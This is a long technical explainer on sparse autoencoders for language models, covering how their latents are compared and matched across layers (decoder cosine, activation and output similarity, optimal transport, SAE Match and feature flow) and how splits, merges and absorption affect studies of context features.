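# How context features split and merge across a language model's layers, as seen with sparse autoencoders

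## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what does it mean for one to split or merge across layers?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into components a person can interpret. One component may be active on French text, another on words for panic. Language models compute in layers, from a dozen to several dozen, and researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder for each, so each layer has its own set of components. Comparing these sets across layers is a way to study how a model handles context, meaning the format, language or persona in which a question is asked, rather than the question itself.

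### The residual stream and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through its layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each token on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described these blocks as communicating through one shared channel, the residual stream. Every block reads the running vector at a token and adds its result back in. If h₉ is the vector after layer 9, then

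h₁₀ = h₉ + (attention output of layer 10) + (MLP output of layer 10).

Unrolled to the bottom of the model, the vector at any layer is the token's original embedding plus everything the blocks have added since.

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so whatever layer 9 put there is still present at layer 10 unless a block adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, perhaps because the stream has limited room. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Still, information in the stream persists by default, so changes between layers need explaining.

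One proposal, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the hidden vector as a sum, f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where fᵢ is the value of feature i on a given input and wᵢ is that feature's fixed direction. A feature might be "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, some directions overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with. This is called interference, and it stays tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning they are zero on most inputs.

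The smallest case has two features and one dimension. One feature pushes the value along that dimension up, and the other pushes it down. If the two are rarely on together, keeping only the positive values recovers the first feature almost without error, and keeping only the negative values recovers the second. No linear readout can match this; according to Shi and colleagues, it can recover at most half of each feature's variance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks trained on sparse synthetic data learn to represent more features than they have dimensions.

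It is less settled whether large language models use superposition. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several unrelated things without superposition, and the dictionary methods it inspired can also find interpretable components when it is absent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model's activity is a sparse sum of unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from data. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, give the standard recipe. Take the residual-stream vector x at one token and one layer. An encoder turns it into a long list of non-negative numbers,

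f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b),

and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the list,

x̂ = D f(x) + c.

Each entry in the list belongs to one latent. The entry is the latent's activation, and the matching column of D is its decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction when active. All the latents together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x),

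where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term charges for activity at a price λ. Developers usually hold the columns of D to length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all its activations, lengthen the columns to compensate, and so lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

The vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. The dictionaries that He et al. built for it have 32K or 128K latents, almost all of which are zero on any one token. The average number of latents active on a token, called the L0, is the usual measure of sparsity. Developers of public dictionaries tend to aim for an L0 between 10 and 150.

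Sparse autoencoders differ in how they decide which latents are active. ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for sparsity. TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, which fixes the number of active latents in advance. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes values below it. The choice affects comparisons between contexts, since under TopK a latent can drop out because others are stronger, even when the signal for it in x is just as strong as in another context. He et al. train with TopK and then switch to a threshold, and they list removing this effect as one of the benefits.

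Nothing in a sparse autoencoder's training refers to meaning, so it helps to distinguish latents from features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) defines a latent as a learned encoder-decoder component, and a feature as a property of the model's representations or behaviour that latents may capture. Many papers use "feature" for both. "This text is in French" is a feature if the model represents or uses it. A latent that fires on French text might capture that feature well, capture it only in news reports, or actually be responding to accented letters. A feature can also be spread over several latents, or a general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one has taken over its role, which researchers call absorption.

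### One dictionary per layer

Public dictionaries now cover every layer of several model families. Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, at four positions in each layer and in two sizes. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with 16k and 256k latents per dictionary and up to a million at four selected depths. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Six of those seven are base models, which have had no training as assistants and so are not well suited to studying personas. Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries for the instruction-tuned models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides them for instruction-tuned Qwen3.

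Each layer's dictionary usually comes from its own training run. *ScopeSAE* (2026) points out that such a dictionary covers only its own layer. The numbering of its latents is also arbitrary, because shuffling the encoder rows and decoder columns together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. So latent 512 at layer 9 has no built-in link to latent 512 at layer 10.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, give a concrete case from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They traced a latent for panic and anxiety through the first six layers. It is number 21891 at layer 0, 19235 at layer 1, 20272 at layer 2 and so on, while the correlation between its activations at one layer and the next never falls below 0.96. McDougall and colleagues met the same duplication from the other side. When they tried to assemble a multi-layer dictionary out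 of single-layer ones, they kept picking latents from different layers for more or less the same concept. (Crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once, avoid the matching problem by giving each latent one activation for all of them.)

### Content, context and the four relations

A context feature is a feature of how or to whom a task is presented. For example, the question "What is 17 + 26?" can be asked plainly, as a multiple-choice item with the options A) 33, B) 43, C) 44 and D) 53, or plainly to a model whose instructions tell it to be a pirate. The task content, the sum of 17 and 26, is the same in all three cases, but the context changes. The multiple-choice format and the pirate persona are context features, and so is French if someone translates the question.

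These variants place different demands on the model. It can answer as a pirate by adding some "Arr" around 43, so the persona doesn't have to affect the arithmetic. The correct multiple-choice answer, the letter B, depends on both the sum and the order of the options, so the model must combine content and format somewhere before the output.

To describe such a meeting in terms of latents, suppose that some measure scores the similarity between a latent at layer 9 and a latent at layer 10, and call the two correspondents if the score passes a threshold. Which measure to use is a hard problem in itself, but the relations are simple to state:

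- Persistence: a latent at layer 9 has exactly one correspondent at layer 10, which has no other correspondent at layer 9.
- Birth: a latent at layer 10 has no correspondent at layer 9. The reverse case is a disappearance.
- Split: one latent at layer 9 has several correspondents at layer 10.
- Merge: several latents at layer 9 have the same correspondent at layer 10.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) refine the idea of a latent's birth by checking which block could have produced it. They compare the latent's decoder direction with those in dictionaries for the previous residual stream and for the layer's own MLP and attention outputs. A latent is "translated" if it has a close match only in the previous stream, "processed" if it also has one in the MLP or attention output, and "newborn" if it has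 one only in the MLP or attention output.

These definitions depend heavily on the threshold. Balcells and colleagues set theirs at a correlation of 0.95 and found that more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. This much turnover is surprising, because information in the residual stream persists by default. Some of it may be an artefact of the threshold, as an idealised split from Suvorikova and colleagues illustrates. A latent in one dictionary has activation z, and several latents in a second dictionary divide up its inputs, each with activation z on its own share and zero elsewhere. The similarity between the parent and a child is then the square root of the child's share of the parent's total squared activation, which is 0.71 for each of two equal children and 0.32 for each of ten. Their model concerns two dictionaries for the same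 location, but this calculation involves only activations, so it also applies to neighbouring layers. For latents that are rarely active, the similarity is close to an ordinary correlation, so a perfect two-way split would count as one disappearance and two births at a threshold of 0.95.

Balcells and colleagues similarly suggested that vanished latents had split or merged, after finding no evidence of them in the part of the next layer's vector that its dictionary fails to reconstruct. To find such cases, they measured sufficiency, which is how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does, and necessity, which is how often the earlier one fires when the later one does. For example, a layer 2 latent for "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data leads to a layer 4 latent that specialises in court evidence. Two latents at layer 1, one for the Baltic region and one for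 place names, especially in Estonia, are both necessary for a layer 2 latent that fires on mentions of Estonia. This resembles an AND, but necessity only shows that the later latent hardly ever fires unless both earlier ones do, not that it fires whenever both do. Other merges resemble an OR. For example, two latents for different names containing "Life" are each sufficient for a single latent for the word.

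An AND merge can combine content with context, whereas an OR merge can discard the context. Suppose layer 9 has one latent for addition and another for multiple-choice items, and layer 10 has a latent that fires only on additions in multiple-choice form. This AND merge produces a joint representation of content and context. Now suppose layer 9 has one latent for plainly worded additions and another for multiple-choice additions, and both lead to a single addition latent at layer 10. After this OR merge, the addition latent no longer distinguishes between formats. A simple count of merges would treat the two cases as the same. Splits differ in a similar way, since an addition latent that splits by format becomes a joint representation of content and context, while one that splits by the size of the numbers does not.

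A definition based on decoder directions may also miss some merges. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that two earlier latents can together push the residual stream into the region where a later latent fires, even though neither points in that latent's direction.

A split across layers is easy to confuse with what the literature calls feature splitting, in which one latent of a small dictionary becomes several in a larger dictionary for the same layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks as the dictionary grows. Both dictionaries describe the same vectors from the same model, the larger one in finer detail. But between layers 9 and 10, both the vectors and the dictionary differ. If the layer 10 dictionary describes its vectors in finer detail, a feature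 that the model carried through unchanged will look as if it had split.

We can then ask at which layers a model represents content and context separately, and at which it represents them jointly. If they are separate, some latents at a layer fire on the sum of 17 and 26 in all three versions, and others fire on the format or the persona whatever the question is. If they are joint, some latents fire only on a combination, such as arithmetic in multiple-choice form. One layer can have both kinds, and the depth at which joint latents become common may differ between the pirate persona and the multiple-choice format.

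## What would make features in two layers the same feature?

Whether a latent persists, splits or merges between layers 9 and 10 depends on what makes two latents count as the same. Researchers use four criteria: the two latents have the same decoder direction, they are active on the same inputs, they have the same effect on the model's output, or they have the same verbal label. Two latents for French text, one at each layer, could meet all four if they point the same way, fire on the same French inputs, make French words more likely to the same degree and are both labelled "French text". But the criteria can also give different results, so latents that count as a split under one may count as unrelated under another.

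### Direction and activation

Suvorikova and colleagues give formulas for every criterion except the label. Write fⱼ(x) for the activation of latent j on a residual-stream vector x, dⱼ for its decoder direction (of length one), and E for an average over the tokens of some set of texts. Direction similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions,

dⱼ · dₖ.

Activation similarity is

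ρⱼₖ = E[fⱼ fₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²]).

It is 0 if the latents are never active on the same token, and 1 if their activations are proportional on every token.

Direction similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even when the dictionary reconstructs every vector perfectly. Suppose all the vectors at some layer lie along one direction g and differ only in their strength z. A dictionary could have one latent for strengths up to 2 and another for strengths above 2, both with direction g. Their direction similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Suppose instead that every vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent can contribute the g₁ part and another the g₂ part, each with activation z, so their activation similarity is 1 and their direction similarity is 0.

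Trained dictionaries show milder versions of both cases. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five dictionaries on the same data from TinyStories-1M, a small language model for children's stories, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. On average, about 1% of the latents in one dictionary had a counterpart in another with a direction similarity of at least 0.7. By activation similarity, about 30% did. Some of this overlap is expected, since these dictionaries have only 64 latents and 16 of them are active on every token. Still, a researcher who compared only directions would have concluded that the dictionaries had almost nothing in common.

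Comparing decoder directions can also make dictionaries look more similar than they are. *Feature Lottery?*, a 2026 paper on how concepts emerge in training, compared the decoder directions of a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small language model, before and after training. The matched directions had a cosine of 0.895 because training had barely turned them from their random starting directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes another cause. The encoder determines when a latent fires, so a latent can have the right decoder direction for a feature but almost never fire on it, because other latents have higher values under TopK.

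### Verbal labels

Matching labels are the easiest criterion to apply and probably the least reliable. A language model usually writes a latent's label after reading passages on which the latent fires. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, the language model then has to predict from the label how strongly the latent will fire on other passages.

The activations of the panic latent that Balcells and colleagues traced through GPT-2 small hardly change from one layer to the next, but its label does. The label is "Terms related to panic and anxiety" at layer 0, "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4, which would suggest that the latent narrows to a single word and then broadens. Conversely, two latents at layers 4 and 5 have almost the same label, about seriousness and urgency, but are active together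 on only 49% of the tokens where at least one of them is active.

A label can also be wrong for a single latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a latent whose published label is web development instructions. Texts written to fit this label did not activate it at all. The latent responds to Dart, a programming language.

### Effect on the output

To measure a latent's effect, one can subtract its contribution from the residual stream and let the later layers run on what remains. If F is the function from the residual stream to the output, the resulting change is

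eⱼ(x) = F(x − fⱼ(x) dⱼ) − F(x),

and the output similarity of two latents is

E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²).

This is 1 if the two removals always change the output in the same proportions, and −1 if they always change it in opposite ways.

A linear approximation shows how this relates to direction and activation. Suppose that the later layers turn a small change in the residual stream into a change in the output by multiplying it by a fixed matrix J. Removing latent j then changes the output by −fⱼ(x) J dⱼ, and the formula simplifies to

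output similarity = ρⱼₖ × cos(J dⱼ, J dₖ).

Output similarity cannot be larger than activation similarity. If two latents both make French words more likely, one in news reports and the other in recipes, but never fire on the same token, their output similarity is 0. To meet this criterion, two latents must have the same effect on the same inputs, which is stricter than having the same effect.

The cosine in this formula compares the directions after the later layers have transformed them, and it can differ a lot from the cosine between the decoder directions. For example, two latents with decoder directions proportional to u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, have a decoder cosine of 0.98. But if v affects the output and u does not, removing one latent has the opposite effect to removing the other. Perpendicular decoder directions can also have identical effects.

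The linear approximation can also be inaccurate, because in a real model J varies with the input and removing a latent entirely may not be a small change. Suppose the output depends on the strength z of some direction as z + Kz³. The slope at z = 0 is 1 for any K, so the approximation predicts that lowering z from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 1. The output actually falls by 1 + K.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often latents with matching directions have matching effects. Li trained dictionaries with different seeds on the same layer, paired their latents one to one by direction, and compared how removing each latent changed the output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original latent's effect. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary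 size. When Li shuffled the partners, none did. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors, so the results may not carry over to language models.

Li also derived how far two latents' contributions differ at the layer itself. Relative to the size of the original latent's contribution, the squared error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the direction similarity, ρ the activation similarity, and r the overall strength of the partner's activations divided by that of the original's. If r = 1 and both similarities are 0.9, the error is 0.38. This is above Li's limit of 0.25, though each 0.9 looks like a good match by itself. Predicting from this error which pairs would pass gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3% of them in any setting. Li added the rule after seeing the main results, but it is encouraging, because it means that direction, activation and strength together nearly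 settled the effect on the output.

### Splits and the transport plan

All these measures score one pair of latents at a time, which is a problem when a latent splits. In another example of the idealised split, dictionary A has a latent for addition, and dictionary B has two children of that latent, one for small numbers and one for large. Both children have the parent's direction, and each copies the parent's activation z on its own share of the inputs. A latent's energy is its average squared activation, and in this example the parent's energy divides 70/30 between the children.

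For the larger child, E[fⱼ fₖ] is 0.7 of the parent's energy, because the product is z² where the child is active and 0 elsewhere. Its activation similarity is therefore 0.7/√(1 × 0.7) = √0.7 ≈ 0.84. For the smaller child it is √0.3 ≈ 0.55.

A one-to-one matching has to pair the parent with the larger child, which leaves the smaller child with no partner or an unrelated one. Even the larger child is not a good replacement, since with c = 1 and r = ρ = √0.7, Li's error is 0.3, just over the limit. By that standard the parent has no equivalent in dictionary B, although the two children together reproduce it exactly. Li tried to allow for such cases by also building replacements from up to eight latents.

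Suvorikova and colleagues instead ask what fraction of a latent's energy goes to each counterpart. They borrow a method called optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations. Here the goods are energy. Let aⱼ be latent j's share of the total energy in dictionary A, and bₖ latent k's share in dictionary B. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers Pⱼₖ in which row j adds up to aⱼ and column k adds up to bₖ. Moving a unit of energy from j to k costs

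cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ),

which is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that are never active together. The chosen plan minimises

Σ cⱼₖ Pⱼₖ + ε × KL(P, ab),

where KL measures how far the plan is from simply spreading each latent's energy over all of dictionary B in proportion to the shares bₖ. A larger ε gives a more blurred plan. The fraction of latent j that goes to latent k is Pⱼₖ/aⱼ, and the total cost Σ cⱼₖ Pⱼₖ measures the mismatch between the dictionaries. (*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) also uses optimal transport, but to compute a distance for each pair of latents separately.)

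In the addition example, 70% of the parent's energy goes to one child and 30% to the other. The columns show that each child gets all of its energy from the parent. An OR merge transposes this table, so that two rows feed one column. The fractions are this clean because the example isolates three latents. With one source and two destinations, the row and column totals determine every entry. In a full dictionary, thousands of latents can be matched to the same counterparts, and the fractions only approximate the split.

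### Absorption can look like a split

Absorption can also produce the same 70/30 row. Suppose dictionary A has a general latent for addition and a specific one for multiple-choice addition, and both are equally active on multiple-choice additions. In dictionary B, the addition latent is inactive on those inputs, and one combined latent makes both contributions. The sparsity penalty encourages this because two activations of 1 add 2λ to the loss, while a single latent pointing midway between the two perpendicular directions needs an activation of only √2, which adds about 1.41λ.

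If multiple-choice items hold 30% of the general latent's energy, the activation similarities are:

| Case | Latent in dictionary A | Similarity to the 70% counterpart | Similarity to the 30% counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Parent | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Absorption | General latent | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Absorption | Specific latent | 0 | 1 |

The parent and the general latent have identical rows, and with little blurring the plan divides the energy of each 70/30. Within the plan, only the columns distinguish the two cases. The combined latent receives half its energy from the general latent and half from the specific one, whereas a child in the split receives all its energy from its parent. Direction also distinguishes them, since the combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the general latent, while a child in this idealised split has a cosine of 1 with its parent.

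Confusing the two cases can lead to wrong conclusions about context. A researcher who followed only the addition latent in dictionary B would see that it does not activate on multiple-choice items, and might conclude that the model represents addition differently in that format, when only the dictionary differs.

### The choice of texts

Activation similarity is an average over a set of texts, so its value for the same two dictionaries can change with the texts used, whereas direction similarity depends only on the decoders.

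Suvorikova and colleagues measured this with their TinyStories-1M dictionaries, using 768 story openings about animals and 768 about family. The average mismatch between dictionaries was 1.028 on the animal stories and 1.054 on the family ones. This 2.6% difference is small but was consistent. When they trained 20 dictionaries, all 190 pairs had a larger mismatch on the family stories. About 64% of the difference came from changes in how much energy each latent had, and 36% from changes in which latents were active together. When they gave every latent equal weight, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

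Individual correspondences changed more between the topics than the average did. Of the 120 transport fractions compared, 91 differed significantly. Whether two latents count as the same feature can also depend on which one you start from. For example, two latents from different dictionaries both fire most strongly on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, 99% of the first latent's energy goes to the second, but this makes up only 55% of the energy that the second receives.

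The overall difference between topics did not replicate in larger models. With ten seeds each for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the confidence intervals for the difference all included zero. Yet in five-seed comparisons of these models, between 55 and 73 of the 120 fractions differed significantly. A stable average can hide many changes in which latents correspond, so a comparison of contexts has to examine more than the average.

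The mismatch was also concentrated in latents with little energy. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents in each larger model by their energy on neutral stories. Between 2 and 16 latents, out of thousands, held half the energy but accounted for only 16–29% of the mismatch. These were often latents for punctuation and common function words. The latents that held the last 10% of the energy accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch. A latent for a pirate persona would hardly fire on neutral stories, so it would probably be in this low-energy group. The latents of most interest for studying context may therefore be the hardest to match.

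Some of this mismatch comes from the blurring. When a Pythia-160M dictionary is compared with itself at the same ε, the plan assigns only 28–29% of the energy to the identical latent. The figure is 73–81% for GPT-2 small and TinyStories-33M, so the fractions for those models are easier to trust.

### From one location to two layers

Suvorikova and colleagues compare only dictionaries trained at the same location in the same model. Some of their formulas need more adjustment than others to compare dictionaries from two layers.

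To measure activation similarity, one can run a text through the model once, record fⱼ at layer 9 and fₖ at layer 10 for every token, and apply the same formula. The formula cancels the difference in scale if activations are generally larger at layer 10. The main difficulty is that the method needs a lot of text, because most latents fire rarely. Balcells and colleagues found that with 2 million tokens, at least 96% of the latent pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together ten times or fewer. With 10 million tokens, this fell to 86%.

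The cosine similarity between two feature directions can be computed across any pair of layers, because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, and it requires no text. But it is only informative under the extra assumption that a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next. There is some reason to expect this, because information persists in the residual stream. Laptev and colleagues found the cosine useful across layers. Balcells and colleagues also tried it, but dropped it after unpromising early results and warned that the organisation of the residual stream might change with depth.

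A feature's direction can change even if the model erases nothing. Suppose a feature has direction g at layer 9, and whenever it is present, layer 10 adds an equally strong contribution in a perpendicular direction v. A latent at layer 10 that captures the whole feature points along g + v. Its cosine with the earlier latent is 0.71, although the two fire on the same inputs. The tuned lens, a method for reading predictions off intermediate layers, needs a separate translation for each layer, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) takes as a sign that such changes are common. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured changes of this kind over longer stretches of layers and found an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions at the start and end of a stretch.

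Two latents can also be connected despite a low cosine. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* looked in Pythia-160M for cases where a latent at layer 7 and a latent in the MLP output of layer 8 together predict a latent in the residual stream after layer 8. In 38,125 of these cases, removing the MLP latent's contribution changed the predicted latent by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of those 38,125, both contributing latents had a cosine below 0.7 with the predicted one. A less complete check in Gemma 3 4B gave 54%. But a cause need not resemble its effect, so these latents may be linked without being the same feature.

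Output similarity is still meaningful across layers because removing a latent at either layer changes the same output. Under the linear approximation, it is again the activation similarity times a cosine, but each direction is now multiplied by its own layer's matrix, J₉ or J₁₀. The two removals also overlap, since removing a latent at layer 9 also removes it at layer 10 if layer 10 merely carries it forward.

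The transport plan needs the most care because each row and column must sum to a latent's share of the energy, so the plan can't represent latents that appear or disappear between layers. If a latent is new at layer 10, its energy still has to come from latents at layer 9, at a transport cost close to 2. New latents also reduce the shares of the old ones. A latent that the model carries through unchanged might have 10% of the energy at layer 9 but only 8% at layer 10, and then at least a fifth of its energy has to go to other latents, as if it had partly split.

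Suvorikova and colleagues define a measure that counts only the energy going to counterparts below some cost limit. This would help identify births, because a new latent would have hardly any energy from sources within the limit. But the measure again requires choosing a threshold. A limit of 0.6 admits only counterparts with a similarity of at least 0.7, so in the 70/30 split it would count the larger child and leave out the smaller one.

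## How are features matched between separately trained dictionaries?

After scoring the similarity of each pair of latents, a researcher needs a rule for choosing which pairs count as matches. Two dictionaries with 16,384 latents each have about 268 million pairs to choose from. The rule matters as much as the score, because some rules can never produce a split or a merge, whatever the scores are.

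### One-to-one assignment

The strictest rule gives every latent exactly one partner. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used it in an early method called SAE Match. They started from the idea that dictionaries for different layers might contain much the same latents in a different order. To recover the order between layers 9 and 10, one looks for a permutation π, which sends each latent j at layer 9 to a latent π(j) at layer 10 and minimises

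Σⱼ ‖uⱼ − v_π(j)‖²,

where the u's are the decoder directions at layer 9 and the v's those at layer 10. For directions of length one, each term equals 2 − 2 uⱼ · v_π(j), so the best permutation is the one with the highest total cosine. Mathematicians know this as the linear assignment problem (n workers, n jobs, lowest total cost), and standard algorithms solve it exactly. No text has to go through the model.

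Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder weights and biases in the sum. On layers 19 and 20 of Google's Gemma 2, they found that matching by decoder directions alone worked about as well as using the full sum, while matching by encoder weights alone worked much worse.

The public dictionaries for Gemma 2 use JumpReLU, so each latent has its own threshold θ. Residual-stream vectors get longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them. To take this into account, Balagansky and colleagues move each threshold into the latent's weights before matching, which they call folding. With w for the latent's encoder weights, b for its encoder bias and d for its decoder direction, folding makes the replacements

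w → w/θ, b → b/θ, d → θd, θ → 1.

Folding doesn't change the dictionary's output. Suppose the encoder gives 3 for a latent with threshold 2. Before folding, the latent contributes 3d. After folding, the encoder gives 1.5, which is above the new threshold of 1, and the latent contributes 1.5 × 2d = 3d.

What folding does to the matching is less obvious. The squared difference between two folded decoder columns is

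θⱼ² + θₖ² − 2θⱼθₖ (uⱼ · vₖ).

The squared thresholds have the same sum under every permutation, so the decoder part of the method now maximises the sum of θⱼθₖ(uⱼ · vₖ) over the chosen pairs. Latents with high thresholds therefore have more influence on the matching. The overall growth of the vectors doesn't affect it, because doubling every threshold at layer 10 would double this sum for every permutation and leave the best permutation unchanged.

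The evidence for folding is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues found that it improved the agreement between labels and made matched latents more likely to be active together. They also reported a lower squared error, but they measured it on folded weights, and folded matching minimises that same error. Laptev and colleagues later found that folding hardly changed the permutation between layers 14 and 15, except when the matching also used the encoder biases.

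### What SAE Match found in Gemma 2

For the main test, Balagansky and colleagues followed 100 latents over 16 layers of Gemma 2 2B and asked a language model whether the verbal labels of matched latents meant the same thing, might mean the same thing, or differed. It judged almost no pairs to be the same before about layer 10, but the share rose after that. For latents followed from layers 10, 12 and 20, label similarity declined gradually with distance but remained substantial for about five layers.

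Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the early failures on uneven sparsity. The L0 of their dictionaries is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and a permutation can't turn 141 active latents into 59. When they chose dictionaries with more similar L0s, the matched latents predicted the next layer's vectors better. Uneven sparsity plausibly explains the failures in the lowest layers, but from layer 5 to layer 10 the L0 only varies between 68 and 77, and almost no labels agreed there either. Their other suggestion, that early latents respond to several unrelated things and so are hard to label, fits those layers better. It would also explain why matched latents in the early layers were still sometimes active together.

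A further test, which didn't use labels, encoded the vector at one layer, reordered the activations according to the permutation, decoded them with the next layer's dictionary, and let the model continue from the result, which amounts to skipping a layer. From about layer 10 on, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But decoding the activations with the dictionary they came from, without any matching, worked at least as well, so the small loss mostly reflects how little a single layer changes the vector.

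To match distant layers, SAE Match can chain its permutations. A latent's partner at layer 12 is then the layer 12 partner of its layer 11 partner:

π₁₀→₁₂(j) ≈ π₁₁→₁₂(π₁₀→₁₁(j)).

Chaining matches between adjacent layers takes 25 matchings for 26 layers, while matching every pair directly would take 325. But errors accumulate along the chain. If 90% of the links at each step were right and the errors were independent, only 59% of five-step chains would be free of errors. Balagansky and colleagues found that chained matches stayed close to direct ones over short distances and then diverged.

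SAE Match pairs latents one to one, so it can't represent a split or a merge. Because every latent gets a partner, it can't represent a birth or a disappearance either. A large squared difference can reveal a bad pair afterwards, but not where the latent really went. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledged that some latents don't match one to one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that encoder and decoder weights can lead to the same assignment even when the paired latents are only moderately similar, so getting the same partner from both is weak evidence of a good match.

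### A merge that the assignment hides

The earlier example of an OR merge shows how matching can go wrong. Layer 9's latents for plainly worded and multiple-choice additions both lead to a single addition latent at layer 10. If 64% of the addition latent's energy comes from plain additions and 36% from multiple-choice ones, its activation similarities with the two earlier latents are √0.64 = 0.8 and √0.36 = 0.6. Each layer also has a latent for multiplication, and layer 10 has a new one for the option letters A to D, which overlaps slightly with multiple-choice additions.

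| Layer 9 latent | Addition (layer 10) | Multiplication (layer 10) | Option letters (layer 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice addition | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The best of the six possible one-to-one assignments pairs plain addition with the addition latent, multiplication with multiplication, and multiple-choice addition with option letters, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.9. The next best, which pairs multiple-choice addition with the addition latent instead, totals 1.5.

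Other rules give different results on the same numbers:

| Rule | Partner of the multiple-choice addition latent | Does the merge show? |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one assignment | Option letters | No |
| Each layer 9 latent takes its nearest layer 10 latent | Addition | Yes |
| Each layer 10 latent takes its nearest layer 9 latent | Option letters | No |
| All pairs above 0.5 correspond | Addition | Yes |

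The model treats plain and multiple-choice additions alike at layer 10. A researcher who relied on the assignment would wrongly conclude that the model carries only plain additions forward as addition and turns multiple-choice additions into something about answer letters.

Nearest-neighbour matching reveals the merge only when the search runs forward, from layer 9 to layer 10. A backward search matches the addition latent to only one predecessor, so it misses one of the two layer 9 latents. A split shows up only in a backward search, which can match several later latents to the same predecessor, because a forward search matches the parent to only one child.

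### Nearest decoder directions

In 2025, Laptev and colleagues replaced the assignment with a nearest-neighbour search, in a method they call feature flow. They match a latent with decoder direction d to the latent k in another dictionary with the highest cosine similarity, d · vₖ. They search backward to find where a latent came from. Several latents can share a predecessor, so feature flow can represent a split, but each latent has only one match in the previous residual stream, so it can't represent a merge of several residual-stream latents. It can show a latent combining predecessors from the previous residual stream, the layer's MLP output and its attention output, because they search all three. Keeping several nearest latents allows both splits and merges, but Laptev and colleagues concentrated on the single nearest.

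Dropping the one-to-one constraint seems to have helped. When Laptev and colleagues used latents at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B to predict the vectors at layer 15, nearest neighbours explained more of the variance than either permutations or the two nearest latents weighted by cosine similarity.

The highest cosine in each of the three places determines whether a latent counts as translated, processed or newborn, and there is a fourth case for latents without a close match anywhere:

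| Case | Previous residual stream | MLP or attention output |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over ("translated") | High | Low |
| Processed | High | High in at least one |
| Newborn | Low | High in at least one |
| Unexplained | Low | Low |

The boundary between high and low cosine similarity differs from layer to layer, and it can change how a latent is classified. For example, a layer 7 latent for particle physics measurements has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and classification, and 0.30 with a layer 6 latent for dark matter. Laptev and colleagues treat the layer 7 latent as processed. However, in an experiment on steering the model's output, they cut the chain wherever the cosine with the previous residual stream fell below 0.5, and by that standard the latent would be newborn.

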